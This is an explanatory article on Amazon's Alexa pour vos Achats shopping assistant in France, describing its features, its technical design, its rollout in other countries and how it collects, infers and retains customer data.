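# Amazon's Alexa shopping assistant in France

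## What Amazon launched in France in November 2026

Alexa pour vos Achats ("Alexa for your purchases") is an AI shopping assistant in Amazon's French store, Amazon.fr. Amazon launched it on November 13, 2026, free for every customer signed in to an account there. Customers type a question in ordinary language, such as what to look for in a coffee machine, and get a written answer with products to choose from. The assistant can also compare products, show how a price has changed over the past year and add items to the basket. It tailors its suggestions to what the customer has bought, searched for and discussed with Alexa, the voice assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers. In other countries, the service is called Alexa for Shopping or a close translation of that name.

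Amazon announced the launch on Friday, November 13, and French technology sites covered it the following Monday, November 16. The earlier date comes from *Alexa pour vos Achats promet le meilleur prix* (Le Recul, 2026), an unsigned review on a little-known French site that tests claims made about AI products. But the review quotes Amazon's French press release of November 13, and the date is consistent with the assistant's start in Germany and Austria on November 12, which Hesse (2026) reported in *Alexa für Shopping*.

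The service was running by the Monday. *Amazon lance une nouvelle assistante shopping personnelle basée sur Alexa en France* (Schmid, 2026), a Phonandroid article, described it as available immediately and free for everyone. Customers don't need an Echo device or a subscription to Prime, Amazon's paid membership programme.

Clubic, another French technology site, covered the launch in *Amazon a lancé Alexa pour vos Achats en France* (Boero, 2026), whose headline adds that the assistant already knows a lot about you ("en sait déjà beaucoup sur vous"). The article's summary describes a free service for all signed-in customers that compares products, tracks prices and learns their habits. Schmid lists what people buy and look for on Amazon among the data the assistant uses, and Amazon was keeping those records before the launch. Someone who has shopped at Amazon.fr for years should therefore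 get tailored suggestions in the first conversation, while the assistant has almost nothing to work with for a new account.

### What a French customer can do with it

Customers open the assistant through the Alexa icon, a blue "a". It is at the bottom of the screen in the Android and iOS phone apps and at the top left of the page on the website. Customers may have to update the app before the icon appears.

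The icon opens a chatbot much like others. Schmid says typical requests include advice on what to buy for a trip and present ideas for a birthday or the end-of-year holidays. The assistant also adds AI-written summaries to search results and product pages, introducing the type of product and the criteria worth checking. Customers can ask for a detailed comparison of two products, or describe a need and receive a personalised buying guide.

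The assistant can also show a product's price history over a year and send an alert when an article falls below a certain price. Amazon advertises help in finding products "au meilleur prix" (at the best price).

Le Recul, working from the press release, reports that the assistant can also fill the basket from past orders and schedule new purchases of everyday products. It writes that these orders go through automatically. In the United States, the function that Amazon calls Scheduled Actions only adds the product to the basket or sends a notice, and the customer still has to review the basket and pay. Le Recul compiled its review from documents and price records and did not use the assistant on an account. The French version may place orders automatically, or Le Recul may have described the same function imprecisely.

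### Language models, agents and personalisation

A large language model, an AI system that generates text using patterns learned from huge amounts of existing text, produces the written answers. A conventional search box matches the customer's words against product listings, which works well for "AA batteries" but badly for a present for a ten-year-old who likes science. A language model can handle the vaguer request because it can turn a description of a person or an occasion into suitable types of product and explain the choice. Amazon says its earlier shopping chatbot, Rufus, used several such models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Amazon's own Nova.

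An AI agent works out the steps towards a goal and carries them out in other software, for example by placing an order, whereas a chatbot that only writes answers leaves every action to the customer. Digital Commerce 360 (2026), a trade publication, described all of Alexa for Shopping as "agentic". Axios, in *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026), used the word only for tools that act on the customer's behalf, such as Auto Buy, which orders a product once its price drops to a figure the customer has set. The narrower use is more helpful because it distinguishes comparing products from spending the customer's money.

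Personalisation means that two customers can ask the same question and get different answers, because the software uses data about each of them. In Amazon's example, a customer asks Alexa, on an Echo with a screen, which detergent is best for a Bosch dishwasher. Later the dishwasher stops, and the customer types the error code into the shopping app without naming the brand. The assistant has stored the brand from the earlier conversation, so it can explain that the code indicates a drying problem and suggest some things to try before calling a technician. This example was scripted for a launch announcement, so it doesn't show how often the assistant gets such things right. The facts that the assistant stores or infers about a customer make up its account memory, and in the United States these can include family members, pets, interests and dietary needs.

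### From Rufus to Alexa pour vos Achats

The French service joins two older products. One is Rufus, a shopping chatbot that Amazon launched in the United States as a beta in February 2024 and extended to all American customers on July 12, according to PPC Land, a site about online advertising. Rufus reached France in October 2024, along with Germany, Italy and Spain.

The first French version of Rufus was a beta that Amazon offered to selected customers of its phone app. They tapped an icon at the bottom right to open a chat box and swiped it away to return to their search results. Rufus could explain what to consider when buying running shoes, list the equipment a beginner needs for climbing, compare lip gloss with lip oil, or suggest games for a rainy day with a five-year-old. Amazon warned that the technology would not always get things right and asked customers to rate the answers with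 a thumb up or down. It did not announce price history, purchases on the customer's behalf or memory carried over from Alexa for the French beta.

The memory came with Alexa+, the version of Alexa that Amazon rebuilt with generative AI (AI that produces new text, speech or images) and first launched in February 2025. Alexa+ holds longer conversations than its predecessor, controls home devices and stores preferences users share with it. It reached France on May 26, 2026, through the Early Access programme, according to the country list in Amazon (2026). Early Access is free for eligible customers, who join by buying a new Echo device of a suitable model, or by registering a compatible one they already own and waiting for an invitation. When Early Access ends, Alexa+ will cost €22.99 a month for people without Prime.

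Amazon presents the French service as one product, but its two parts have different access requirements. Anyone with an Amazon.fr account can open Alexa pour vos Achats, while Alexa+ still requires a device or an invitation. A customer who has never spoken to Alexa can use the shopping assistant, but it can draw only on their orders, searches and other activity in the store, so their experience may be rather different from that of a customer with earlier Alexa conversations.

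Amazon had already joined the two products in the United States on May 13, 2026, thirteen days before Alexa+ arrived in France. The combined product, Alexa for Shopping, replaced Rufus. Rajiv Mehta, Amazon's vice president of conversational shopping, told Axios that more than 300 million customers had used Rufus in 2025. *About Alexa for Shopping*, an Amazon help page for American customers, describes one assistant with a shared memory. Conversations carry over between the website, the shopping app, Echo speakers, Fire tablets and Fire TV. Alexa uses what people tell an Echo to shape its suggestions in the store, and draws on what they browse and buy there when it answers them elsewhere.

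The merger also made the assistant much more prominent on the page. American customers had to click a blue and orange icon to open Rufus, but the new tool appears by default in the search bar and answers when the query calls for it, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Even people who had never looked for a chatbot would now see one. The French launch came exactly six months later.

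### The launch in other countries

Amazon introduced or renamed the service in France and at least four other countries within two days. The launches and name changes in Germany, Austria, Canada and Japan came on November 12, about two weeks before Black Friday.

The German and Austrian version looks closest to the French one. It is free, requires neither a Prime membership nor an Echo device, and combines Rufus with Alexa+. *Alexa für Shopping startet in Deutschland* (Schock, 2026) lists AI summaries, comparisons, deal notifications, automated reorders and a price history that customers can view over 30, 90 or 365 days.

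Canadians got most of the same functions, though Amazon spread the rollout over a week. Blake (2026), in *Amazon Launches Alexa for Shopping in Canada*, called the year of price history perhaps the most useful of them, because customers could check whether a Black Friday discount was real. The Canadian launch lacked price alerts, which French customers had from the start. Amazon told Blake that more features, the main one being price alerts, would follow in the coming weeks and months.

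In Japan, Amazon renamed Rufus "Alexa for Shopping" and made it part of the Alexa family of services, according to CoRRiENTE's *Amazon、AIショッピングアシスタント「Rufus」を「Alexa for Shopping」に刷新* (2026). Japanese customers can apparently see only the last 90 days of prices. That figure comes from AiSeek's *Amazon renames shopping AI in Japan* (2026), a machine-generated news digest, and deserves some caution.

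Amazon had released a much more limited version in the United Arab Emirates in September. It opened a beta to selected customers and promised to extend it to everyone over the following weeks. The assistant helped people research a type of product, find gifts and compare options. Amazon planned to add closer personalisation and links to Alexa devices in the months ahead. A likely reason for the limited release is that Alexa+ was not available in the Emirates, which were absent even from Amazon's late-October list of countries where it offers the service. France had had Alexa+ for almost six months when its shopping assistant arrived.

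### Which functions have reached France

Alexa for Shopping has different functions in different countries, so American descriptions are a poor guide to what customers find on Amazon.fr. In the table, "confirmed" means that Schmid or Le Recul describes the function for France. "US only" marks functions that Amazon or the press has announced for American customers and that neither French account mentions. "Unknown" marks functions that both American and Canadian customers have, so a French version is plausible, but the French accounts don't establish whether it exists.

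| Function | Status in France | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in ordinary language | Confirmed | Schmid |
| AI summaries in search results and on product pages | Confirmed | Schmid |
| Comparisons and personalised buying guides | Confirmed | Schmid |
| One-year price history and price alerts | Confirmed | Schmid, Le Recul |
| Refilling the basket from past orders | Confirmed | Le Recul |
| Scheduled purchases | Confirmed, details unclear | Le Recul |
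| Auto Buy at a set price | US only | Amazon, Axios |
| Shop Direct and Buy for Me | US only | Amazon |
| Shopping by text message | US only, for some customers | Loupia, Begeek |
| Questions typed into the main search bar | Unknown | Amazon, Blake |
| Viewing and changing the account memory by asking | Unknown | Amazon, Blake |
| Tracking orders through the chat | Unknown | Amazon, Blake |
| The full Amazon store on Echo Show screens | Unknown | Amazon, Blake |

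Le Recul mentions automatic orders in France, but in connection with scheduled purchases of household goods. This is not evidence that French customers can use Auto Buy, which lets a customer name a price and has the assistant buy the product when it reaches that price.

In the United States, the assistant's Shop Direct feature shows products from other online shops. Buy for Me can purchase some of them from those shops, using the customer's main address and credit card. Le Recul reports that every recommendation in the French service leads to an Amazon product page, which is consistent with neither feature being available in France.

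Amazon introduced shopping by text message only days before the French service opened. Loupia (2026), in *Après avoir bloqué l’IA de Meta, Amazon propose de faire ses achats*, reported on November 7 that a customer can text Alexa and the assistant will find the item, add it to the basket and place the order. Begeek's *Amazon veut faire d’Alexa un assistant shopping par SMS avant Noël* (2026) adds that only some American customers have access, and that they can also compare prices, manage orders and find a product from a photo. Six weeks earlier, Amazon had blocked Meta's AI agent, Muse, from its store. Begeek sees the text service as part of the same contest, in which Amazon is trying to keep control of online purchases as other companies' agents begin to make them.

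## How the assistant answers questions and makes purchases

Amazon has explained the technology mainly in articles about Rufus and the American service, and much less is public about France. The French assistant merges Rufus and Alexa+, so it probably runs on much the same system. In November 2025, Amazon wrote that Bedrock, its cloud platform for AI models, had let it launch Rufus in new countries quickly and with little extra effort. Schmid doesn't name any models, and Amazon doesn't appear to have said which ones answer questions in French.

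At the American launch, Amazon gave the example of a customer who asks Alexa, on an Echo, to remember that their nephew's fifth birthday is on July 29. A couple of weeks before the birthday, the customer opens the shopping app and asks for help choosing a present. The assistant suggests toys that suit the boy's age and will arrive on time, from building sets to action figures. The example leaves out the steps in between, but Amazon's technical articles cover most of them.

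### Recognising the question

If an American customer types the request into the main search bar, the software first has to distinguish it from an ordinary search, which is usually short. *Exploring Query Understanding for Amazon Product Search* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 80% of Amazon searches have fewer than six words, and more than 90% are combinations of product attributes, such as "red shoes for running".

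Luo and colleagues, who worked on Amazon's search engine, describe a language model that does three jobs when a customer types a question instead of keywords. It sorts the question into one of four groups: product searches, requests for help with orders or Amazon's policies, general knowledge, and sensitive subjects. It checks whether the customer has changed the topic since the last message. It also rewrites the question as keywords that the search engine can handle. Only product questions start a search. The request about the nephew is one of these, and its keywords might be "toys for 5 year old boy".

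In real searches, rewriting questions as keywords reduced the share of irrelevant products in the top 16 results from 24% to about 6%. In conversations with several messages, the share fell from 50% to 24%. Later messages are harder because a request such as "something cheaper for him" makes sense only with the earlier ones. These figures are from 2024 and describe the search engine, so they aren't an error rate for today's assistant. However, if the system misreads a question at this stage, the later stages have the wrong products to work with.

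According to the same paper, Amazon used one multilingual model to work out what type of product a customer wanted, instead of building a model for each country. It did about as well as the single-country models in the United States and Germany and slightly worse in Japan. Luo and colleagues also tested a tool that picks out brands, colours and titles in searches in several languages, including French. Some of these shared tools were therefore already processing French customers' searches two years before the launch.

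Rufus used a component called the query planner to classify each question and help find information for the answer, according to *How Rufus doubled their inference speed and handled Prime Day traffic*, an article by Amazon engineers reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub. Rufus couldn't start writing until the planner had finished, so on Prime Day 2024, one of Amazon's busiest sales, the planner had to finish within 300 milliseconds.

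To meet the limit, the engineers changed how the planner generated text. A language model normally generates one token (a word or part of a word) per full pass through the model. The engineers added small layers that predict several of the next tokens at once, and a check that keeps the predictions that fit together. This doubled the speed and halved the running cost.

### Choosing a model

A router then assigns the request to a language model. Amazon uses Claude Sonnet, Nova and a custom model built on data from its store. It reaches all three through Bedrock, which hosts models from several companies and lets Amazon's software call them all the same way.

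The choice of model depends on the type of question. In Amazon's examples, a smaller, faster model can answer "what is the wattage on this drill?", while planning a camping trip or finding a present for the customer's mother takes more reasoning, more messages and perhaps a web search. Finding the nephew's present is closer to these more complex tasks, so a larger model probably handles it.

Rufus originally used only the custom model. Amazon had considered existing models, but most did badly on its shopping tests, and others were larger, slower and more expensive. But each round of training the custom model could take weeks or months, while other companies kept releasing more capable models. Bedrock let Amazon add those models as they came out, and Amazon says development became more than six times faster.

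Amazon hasn't published the router's policy or the size and design of the custom model, according to DEJAN's *Rufus*, an outside analysis. Amazon says it balances answer quality, speed and engagement when it selects a model for each type of question. Engagement is a doubtful guide to quality. One of Amazon's measures is the number of messages in a conversation, and a customer may send many messages because the first answer was bad. The router can also send a complicated request to a small model, and the customer may then get a fluent answer that leaves out much of what they asked for.

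### Looking things up

The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation. Before the model answers, software fetches material related to the question and adds it to the model's input, and the model bases its answer on that material. A model that relied only on its training would miss toys released since then and could not give today's price.

*The technology behind Amazon's GenAI-powered shopping assistant, Rufus*, an article on Amazon's research site, lists Rufus's main sources as the product catalogue, customer reviews, and the questions and answers that customers post on product pages. Rufus could also query the store's internal services. According to another Amazon article, on HKU SPACE AI Hub, the sources also include Amazon's search results for the customer's query. Amazon says the assistant also draws on publications such as The New York Times, Good Housekeeping and Vogue for information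 on products and trends.

Which source is useful depends on the question. Amazon's example questions at Rufus's launch included "is this jacket machine washable?" and "is this cordless drill easy to hold?". The product listing should answer the first, but only people who have held the drill can help with the second. For a shopper choosing a toy for a five-year-old nephew, the catalogue can list toys with the manufacturers' recommended ages, and reviews may mention whether other five-year-olds managed to build a particular set.

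The assistant bases its answers on the sources it retrieves, so it can repeat their errors. Amazon Science counts customer reviews among the sources that Rufus treats as reliable, but reviewers can be mistaken or dishonest, and a seller can enter the wrong age range for a product. Even an accurate summary of a false review gives the customer false information. The search can also miss the best product, leaving the model to choose from the others, and the model can misreport a correct source.

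Amazon also uses Nova Web Grounding, a tool that finds and cites web pages. Amazon says the tool significantly reduces defects in answers but gives no figure.

### Adding the account memory

The assistant gets the age and birthday of the customer's nephew from the account memory, which the app shares with their Echo.

Amazon hasn't published the details of how a stored fact, such as a customer's birthday, reaches the model. The fact has to be supplied somehow, because a language model doesn't by itself retain what a customer told it in an earlier conversation. Amazon has described two ways of supplying a customer's order history, and the memory may well work similarly. If a question is plainly about past orders, the system can include the order history in the model's input from the start. Otherwise the model can retrieve it by calling a tool, a function in other software that returns information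 or carries out an action. Including the history from the start requires fewer calls to the model and, Amazon says, gives more predictable results.

The memory affects search results as well as written answers. In Amazon's examples, when a customer with a golden retriever asks about a robot vacuum cleaner, the assistant emphasises how well the vacuum picks up pet hair, and a customer who prefers organic food sees organic tomatoes first when searching for pasta ingredients.

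Another of these examples shows how hard it can be to trace a suggestion. A customer has told the assistant that their two sons, aged five and eight, love sports. When the customer asks for present ideas, the assistant suggests books about athletes, sports clothes and sports video games for the Xbox. The example includes no reason for choosing the Xbox. The software may have found one among the family's past orders, or the model may have suggested it without any record of one. In the second case, the parents could end up with a game for a console they don't own.

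Stored facts also go out of date. If the assistant records that a customer's nephew is five but not his date of birth, its suggestions a year later will be for a child a year too young. Purchases can be misleading too, because someone who once ordered dog food for a neighbour may not have a dog. American customers can ask the assistant what it remembers about them and correct any errors, but they have to think to do so.

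### Writing the answer

The model now has the question, a set of toys and the facts about the nephew, and it writes the answer one token at a time. The app displays the text as it arrives, so the customer can start reading before the answer is complete.

The model also writes hidden instructions for what the app should display and where. Other software follows these instructions and fills in current data from the store's systems, a step that Amazon Science calls hydration. According to DEJAN, the data include products, prices, shipping and deals. This is sensible because language models tend to get exact figures wrong, and a database can supply them directly. However, a product card can still show the correct price next to a sentence that describes the product incorrectly.

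Suppose the assistant recommends a building set. It mentions the birthday on July 29, describes the set as suitable from age five, adds that other buyers found it easy to put together, and calls it a good first set. The card gives a price of $25 and delivery on July 24. This answer is invented, but each part would have a different origin:

| Part of the answer | Where it comes from | What can go wrong |
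|---|---|---|
| The nephew turns five on July 29 | Account memory | Alexa misheard the date, or the customer got it wrong |
| The set is suitable from age five | Catalogue | The seller entered the wrong age |
| Other buyers found it easy to put together | Reviews, in the model's summary | The reviews are false, or the summary exaggerates them |
| It costs $25 and arrives on July 24 | Current store data | The price or delivery date changes before the customer orders |
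| It's a good first set | The model | The boy already has a box full of them |

The memory in this example contains nothing about what the boy likes or owns, so "a good first set" is a generalisation about five-year-olds. The customer knows the boy and is better placed to judge what would suit him.

After an answer, the customer can type another question or tap one that the assistant suggests. In *Question Suggestion for Conversational Shopping Assistants Using Product Metadata*, Amazon researchers Vedula, Rokhlenko and Malmasi (2024) proposed a way for language models to write such suggestions from product data. They wanted questions that were useful, varied and, above all, answerable, since customers often don't know what they can ask. Answerable questions will tend to be about whatever the seller chose to put in the listing, so a customer who relies on them may never ask about a weakness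 that the listing leaves out.

Amazon uses customers' thumb ratings for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes well-rated answers more likely later. The ratings are better evidence of whether an answer was clear than of whether it was right. A customer buying a building set for a nephew can see at once that the advice is easy to follow, but won't find out whether he can build the set until he tries.

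### Filling the basket and scheduling purchases

The assistant uses the same kind of tool to look things up and to act. One tool returns the order history, and another adds a product to the basket. If the customer likes the building set, they can ask the assistant to add it, but they still have to review the basket and check out to buy it.

The more useful requests draw on past orders, such as "add my regular dog treats". Customers can also photograph a handwritten shopping list and have the assistant find the items. One of Amazon's examples, "Reorder everything we used to make pumpkin pie last week", takes some guesswork, because Amazon knows what the customer bought but not what went into the pie. The assistant could leave out flour that the customer had bought earlier. When an item is unavailable, it can also suggest an alternative, which may not be the one the customer wants. Customers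 can catch these mistakes when they review the order before checkout, though someone who has asked for twenty items at once may not look closely at each.

Scheduled Actions work similarly but run later, once or repeatedly. A customer can have pet food added to the basket every month, or set conditions. Amazon's example is adding a sunscreen if its price drops to $10 and the customer hasn't bought it in the past two months. American customers still confirm each purchase at checkout, so a badly worded schedule can put an unwanted item in the basket but won't charge them for it. If Le Recul is right that scheduled purchases in France go through automatically, French customers approve them when they set up the schedule, and a mistake could cost them money every month.

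By October 2026 the American assistant could carry out more than 100 everyday actions across Amazon. Some change future orders without going through the basket. Customers with Subscribe & Save, Amazon's programme of regular deliveries, can tell the assistant to skip the next delivery or to "change my delivery to every three months". Amazon doesn't mention a separate confirmation for these commands. If the assistant changes the wrong subscription, the customer may not notice until an expected delivery doesn't arrive.

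### Auto Buy

Auto Buy lets customers approve a purchase that may happen months later or never. American Prime members make the request in ordinary language, such as "purchase this t-shirt when it's $15 or less". The language model interprets the request and creates a record in Amazon's price-alert service. Conventional software then manages the record and acts on it, according to Amazon, so the model doesn't have to re-evaluate the price each day.

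When the price reaches the target, the system completes the purchase within 30 minutes without asking the customer to confirm it. It charges the customer's default payment method, sends the product to the default address and notifies the customer, who can cancel free of charge within 24 hours of the order. If the price doesn't reach the target within six months, the request expires, unless the customer cancels it earlier.

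Slickdeals, an American site where shoppers share bargains, lists further limits on Auto Buy from when the assistant was still called Rufus. The feature worked only for products that Amazon itself stored and shipped. Customers could have up to 200 active requests but buy only one unit of each product, and coupons didn't apply. They could type a request on the website but had to finalise it in the phone app.

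Most of the risk comes from how the model interprets the original request. "Buy these headphones when they're 30% off" could mean 30% below today's price or 30% below the list price, which may be very different amounts. The model could also attach the request to the wrong colour or size. Conventional software would then carry out the mistaken instruction exactly. It's worth checking the product and target price before finalising the request, and updating the default address after any move in the following six months.

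The 24-hour limit helps customers who see the notification in time. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, considers this use of AI promising but points out that customers have to trust Amazon to charge their card automatically. Customers set the price themselves, so if the order follows their request correctly, the product can't cost more than they agreed to pay.

### Buy for Me and orders by voice

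To buy a product from another shop with Buy for Me, the customer taps a button on the product's page in the Amazon app, then confirms the delivery address, taxes, shipping fees and payment method on an Amazon checkout page. According to Amazon, an AI agent then goes to the other shop's website and fills in its checkout form with the customer's encrypted name, address and payment details.

The customer approves the full cost immediately before the purchase, unlike with Auto Buy. The purchase can still go wrong afterwards, on a website that Amazon doesn't control. The shop may have changed its price or sold out since Amazon last collected the information, or the agent may select the wrong option on an unfamiliar form.

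People with Alexa+ can also order by speaking. Amazon's *Shopping with Alexa+*, a help page for American customers, lists commands such as "buy [item] now" and "check out my cart". In one of Amazon's examples, an Echo announces that a laptop has dropped to the price the customer was waiting for, and the customer tells Alexa to buy it. Alexa uses the default address and payment settings for these orders, and Amazon's *What Do I Need to Place Orders with Alexa?* advises customers to check their purchasing settings in the Alexa app.

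## What Amazon's own documents say about customer data

Boero's remark in Clubic that the assistant already knows a lot about its users is close to Amazon's advertising. In France, Amazon presents Alexa pour vos Achats as a personal assistant that gets to know the customer, according to Le Recul. At the American launch, Amazon quoted its vice president Rajiv Mehta, who compared Alexa for Shopping to "an expert personal shopper who already knows you". So there is no real dispute that the assistant uses a lot of personal data, but it's harder to work out which data it uses and how much of the result is guesswork.

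Amazon publishes separate documents for each country. The French Alexa terms date from October 17, 2026, about four weeks before the launch. Le Recul, which consulted them along with the press release, reports that Amazon keeps customers' exchanges with Alexa, their lists and their purchase history to personalise the answers. Details such as how deletion works come from Amazon's American and British documents, neither of which is an exact guide to France. The *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026) for the United States date from May 14, the day after Alexa for Shopping opened there, so they fit the current product, but Amazon wrote them for American customers. The *Privacy Notice* (2024) for the United Kingdom is legally closer to France, because Amazon's Luxembourg companies issue it jointly with a British one and it refers to EU law, but it is more than two years older than the French assistant.

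### What Amazon collects and infers

Some of the data comes from what customers type or say to the assistant. A conversation invites more detail than a search box does. In one of Amazon's examples, a customer chats about a cat's favourite foods, and the assistant can then recommend treats in those flavours. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, written for American customers, also list the notes, calendars, emails and attachments that people send to Alexa. Amazon uses this data to answer requests and to personalise and improve its services.

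Amazon says it personalises the American store using customers' conversations with the assistant, purchases, searches, reviews and products saved to their Lists. Only the conversations are new, which helps explain the word "already" in Clubic's headline. The British privacy notice also covers cookies and the information Amazon receives when a customer's browser loads Amazon content on another company's website.

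Alexa itself is a third source of customer data. An Echo sends audio to Amazon's servers when it detects its wake word, usually "Alexa", and Amazon's software turns the recording into text. The device sometimes mishears another word as the wake word, so an account can contain recordings that nobody meant to make. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices and Your Privacy*, a British help page, the company also tracks the songs people listen to and receives the type, features and status of any smart-home device they control through Alexa.

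The American terms also include linked email accounts, shopping history and "sensory data" from Alexa devices, but don't define "sensory data". Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2025) for the United Kingdom mention neither sensory data nor shopping history. Le Recul's summary for France includes purchase history, so the newer French terms may be closer to the American ones.

Amazon draws conclusions from all these records. If a customer regularly buys non-dairy milk, for example, Amazon may recommend other non-dairy groceries. American customers can see some of the conclusions on a page called About You, which Amazon opened in May 2026. *A les fesses plates* (Loupia, 2026) reported that Amazon had concluded that one customer had a flat bottom and that another had married a man with skinny legs. *What does Amazon actually think of you?* (Hurley, 2026) described the profiles as highly specific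 and occasionally blunt.

Such remarks may be rude but accurate, and they may rest on evidence the customer supplied without thinking about it. Amazon uses product reviews for personalisation, and a customer who writes that a pair of trousers sags at the back reveals something about their figure. Buying non-dairy milk is more ambiguous, since the buyer could have an allergy, be vegan or like oat milk in coffee.

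| Data | Main document | Stated use | Control offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to the assistant: questions, preferences, notes | Amazon, Alexa FAQs (US) | Answering requests, personalising and improving services | Review and delete chats, or set automatic deletion |
| Recorded in the shop: orders, searches, browsing, lists, reviews | Amazon, Privacy Notice (UK) | Handling orders, recommending products, showing ads | Edit browsing history, remove recommendations, change ad preferences |
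| From Echo devices and other services: recordings, music, smart-home data | Amazon, Alexa privacy page (UK) | Carrying out requests, personalising and improving services | Delete recordings, stop saving them, switch off the microphone |
| Inferred: tastes, household, belongings | Amazon, article on About You (US) | Tailoring recommendations | View, correct or remove details |

Customers have the most direct control over conversations and recordings, which they can delete themselves. The settings for shopping records mostly change what Amazon shows customers and leave the order history in place. When a customer updates their account information, Amazon usually keeps a copy of the previous version, according to the British notice.

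### How data move between Alexa and the shop

Amazon says that conversations and preferences "flow in both directions" between Alexa devices and the shop. In one American example, a parent uses an Echo to brainstorm ideas for a daughter's science fair and settles on a homemade volcano. The next day, the parent asks in the shopping app for supplies for the project "that we talked about". The assistant recommends materials for a volcano, although the parent hasn't mentioned one in the app. The parent refers to the earlier conversation on purpose, so the result is probably welcome.

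In another, less clear-cut example, a customer tells an Echo Show that their sourdough starter, called Doughy, needs feeding every 12 hours. The shopping assistant can then suggest flour and fermentation tools. The remark becomes shopping data even though the customer was only talking about bread. Some people will appreciate the suggestion, while others would prefer that Amazon not use their kitchen conversations for shopping.

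Alexa can also use a customer's order history when it makes recommendations on an Echo. According to the American FAQs, with Alexa+ Amazon may share relevant details about a customer with the developers of skills, which are apps that other companies make for Alexa. If a customer asks a music skill for a holiday playlist, Alexa may pass on information from earlier discussions about snorkelling gear and beach destinations. The developer doesn't receive voice recordings. The British help page describes a narrower exchange, in which the skill gets the content of the request and, if the customer has allowed it, their location.

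In France, Alexa pour vos Achats uses customers' conversations with Alexa to tailor its suggestions. Amazon explicitly describes the opposite flow, from the shop to Alexa, only in its American documents. Data probably flows that way in France too, because Amazon links both services to the same account, but this is an inference from how the product works elsewhere.

At launch, the full exchange was available to only part of the French public because Alexa+ was still in Early Access. On November 24, Journal du Net's *Alexa+* (2026) reported that Amazon was preparing to open Alexa+ to the general public in France. It's unclear whether the French shopping assistant also uses what people told the original Alexa. The American FAQs are little help because they describe Alexa+ as available only in English.

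### Households that share an account

According to Amazon's American help page, Alexa keeps the context for the profile the customer is logged into. People who use separate profiles should therefore get separate suggestions. If a family shares one profile, the assistant has a single record that mixes everyone's interests. A teenager's questions about guitar strings could fill a parent's suggestions with guitar accessories, and a search for a partner's birthday present could reveal the present to the partner.

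Alexa can partly tell people apart by their voices. When a customer creates a voice ID, Amazon builds an acoustic model of their voice, which Alexa uses to recognise and address them. The help page doesn't mention whether the shopping assistant uses voice IDs to separate what it remembers about each person. A voice ID also can't identify someone who types on a shared family phone or computer.

Sharing also affects privacy within the home. The account holder can play the recordings Alexa has saved and read the transcripts, which may include a partner's or guest's questions. In the British version, if a customer turns on deletion by voice, anyone with access to the device can delete recordings from the account.

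Under both the American and British terms, the person who accepts them does so on behalf of everyone who uses Alexa under the account. A visiting friend is unlikely to know the terms exist. Under the British privacy notice, people under 18 may use Amazon's services only with a parent or guardian involved, but a child can talk to any Echo within earshot.

### Seeing, correcting and deleting data

The account memory and the history of conversations are separate, and customers manage them in different places. An American customer who wanted the assistant to stop making suggestions for a cat that had died would need several steps:

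1. Ask the assistant "What do you know about me?" or open About You. In the phone app, the page is under the Me tab, after a tap on the customer's name. On the website, the customer hovers over their name above "Account & Lists", clicks on it and chooses About You.
2. Correct the detail about the cat, or remove it so that Amazon no longer uses it for personalisation.
3. Open Alexa Privacy, either on the website or under More in the Alexa app, and choose Review Alexa History. This shows requests together with Alexa's responses, including shopping conversations. Related requests may appear as one chat.
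4. Delete the chats that mention the cat.

Amazon says it may keep other records after a customer deletes recordings, transcripts and typed requests, including information the customer provided, products they searched for and actions Alexa took. It gives remembering the customer's preferences as one reason. Somebody who deletes every conversation about their cat may therefore still see recommendations for cat treats. Old orders of cat food also remain in the purchase history, and the software could infer from them again that the customer has a cat.

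While Amazon processes a deletion request, it may continue to use the data to personalise answers. It may keep copies that it no longer links to the customer, as well as any systems it has already trained on the data. Amazon also warns that Alexa may misinterpret a spoken deletion request, so checking the history afterwards is sensible.

It isn't yet clear whether French customers have About You or can ask the assistant what it remembers. The British documents describe older controls that are more likely to have French equivalents. Customers can edit their browsing history, remove products from their recommendations, and delete voice recordings one at a time, by date range or all at once. They can also use a page called Request My Data to formally request access to their personal data, or its correction or deletion.

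Amazon stores Alexa history separately for each national store, so a customer who has switched from Amazon.co.uk to Amazon.fr while using Alexa has to delete their recordings for both stores to remove them all.

### Whether customers can switch the assistant off

According to Le Recul, Amazon's American customer service acknowledges that customers can't turn off Alexa for Shopping. Amazon's American help page is consistent with that reply, which isn't a formal policy. The page explains how to review and manage conversations and rate answers, but it has no instructions for turning the assistant off.

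Le Recul attributes the answer only to the United States. Amazon doesn't appear to have published an answer for France, so the American one doesn't show whether French customers have a setting that Americans lack.

French customers can avoid giving the assistant new conversations by ignoring the Alexa icon, but AI summaries will still appear in search results and on product pages, and Amazon will still record orders and searches. Signing out should stop the personalised assistant, because the service is for signed-in customers. The British notice advises people who want to browse without linking the activity to their account to sign out and disable cookies. However, customers who block cookies can't add products to the basket or check out, so signing out is a reasonable way to research a sensitive purchase but not to complete it on Amazon.

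Other settings reduce the data without affecting the assistant. Customers can press a button on an Echo to cut power to its microphones, tell Amazon not to save voice recordings, or opt out of ads based on their interests. None of these stops the shop from using past orders to make suggestions.

### Retention, training and advertising

Amazon gives fixed retention periods for only some of the data:

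| Data | How long Amazon keeps it | Country of the document |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa recordings, transcripts and typed requests, if the customer chooses automatic deletion | 3 or 18 months | US |
| Transcripts and typed requests, if the customer chooses not to save recordings | 30 days after the last message in a chat | US |
| Transcripts of voice requests in the shopping app | Until the customer deletes them | US |
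| Voice ID that Alexa no longer recognises | 3 years | UK |
| Visual ID, used to recognise a face | 18 months without recognition | UK |
| Purchase history | As long as Amazon needs it for its stated purposes | UK |

The last row is the most important for the shopping assistant. One stated purpose of keeping purchase history is to make recommendations more relevant. Amazon will have that purpose for as long as someone remains a customer, so the rule sets no practical limit on how long Amazon keeps the history. Amazon's article on About You gives no retention period for the details in the account memory.

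Amazon explains how it uses customer data for training more clearly than how customers can refuse. In the American FAQs, it says it uses interactions with Alexa to train its machine learning models, and that people review an "extremely small sample" of them. It may also use shopping conversations to improve the systems behind product search. Customers can control how Amazon uses their voice recordings for improvement in Manage Your Alexa Data, and Amazon says they can decide whether its staff may review recordings manually. The description of this setting covers recordings but not typed requests, so customers who only type to the shopping assistant can't tell from it whether they have the same choice.

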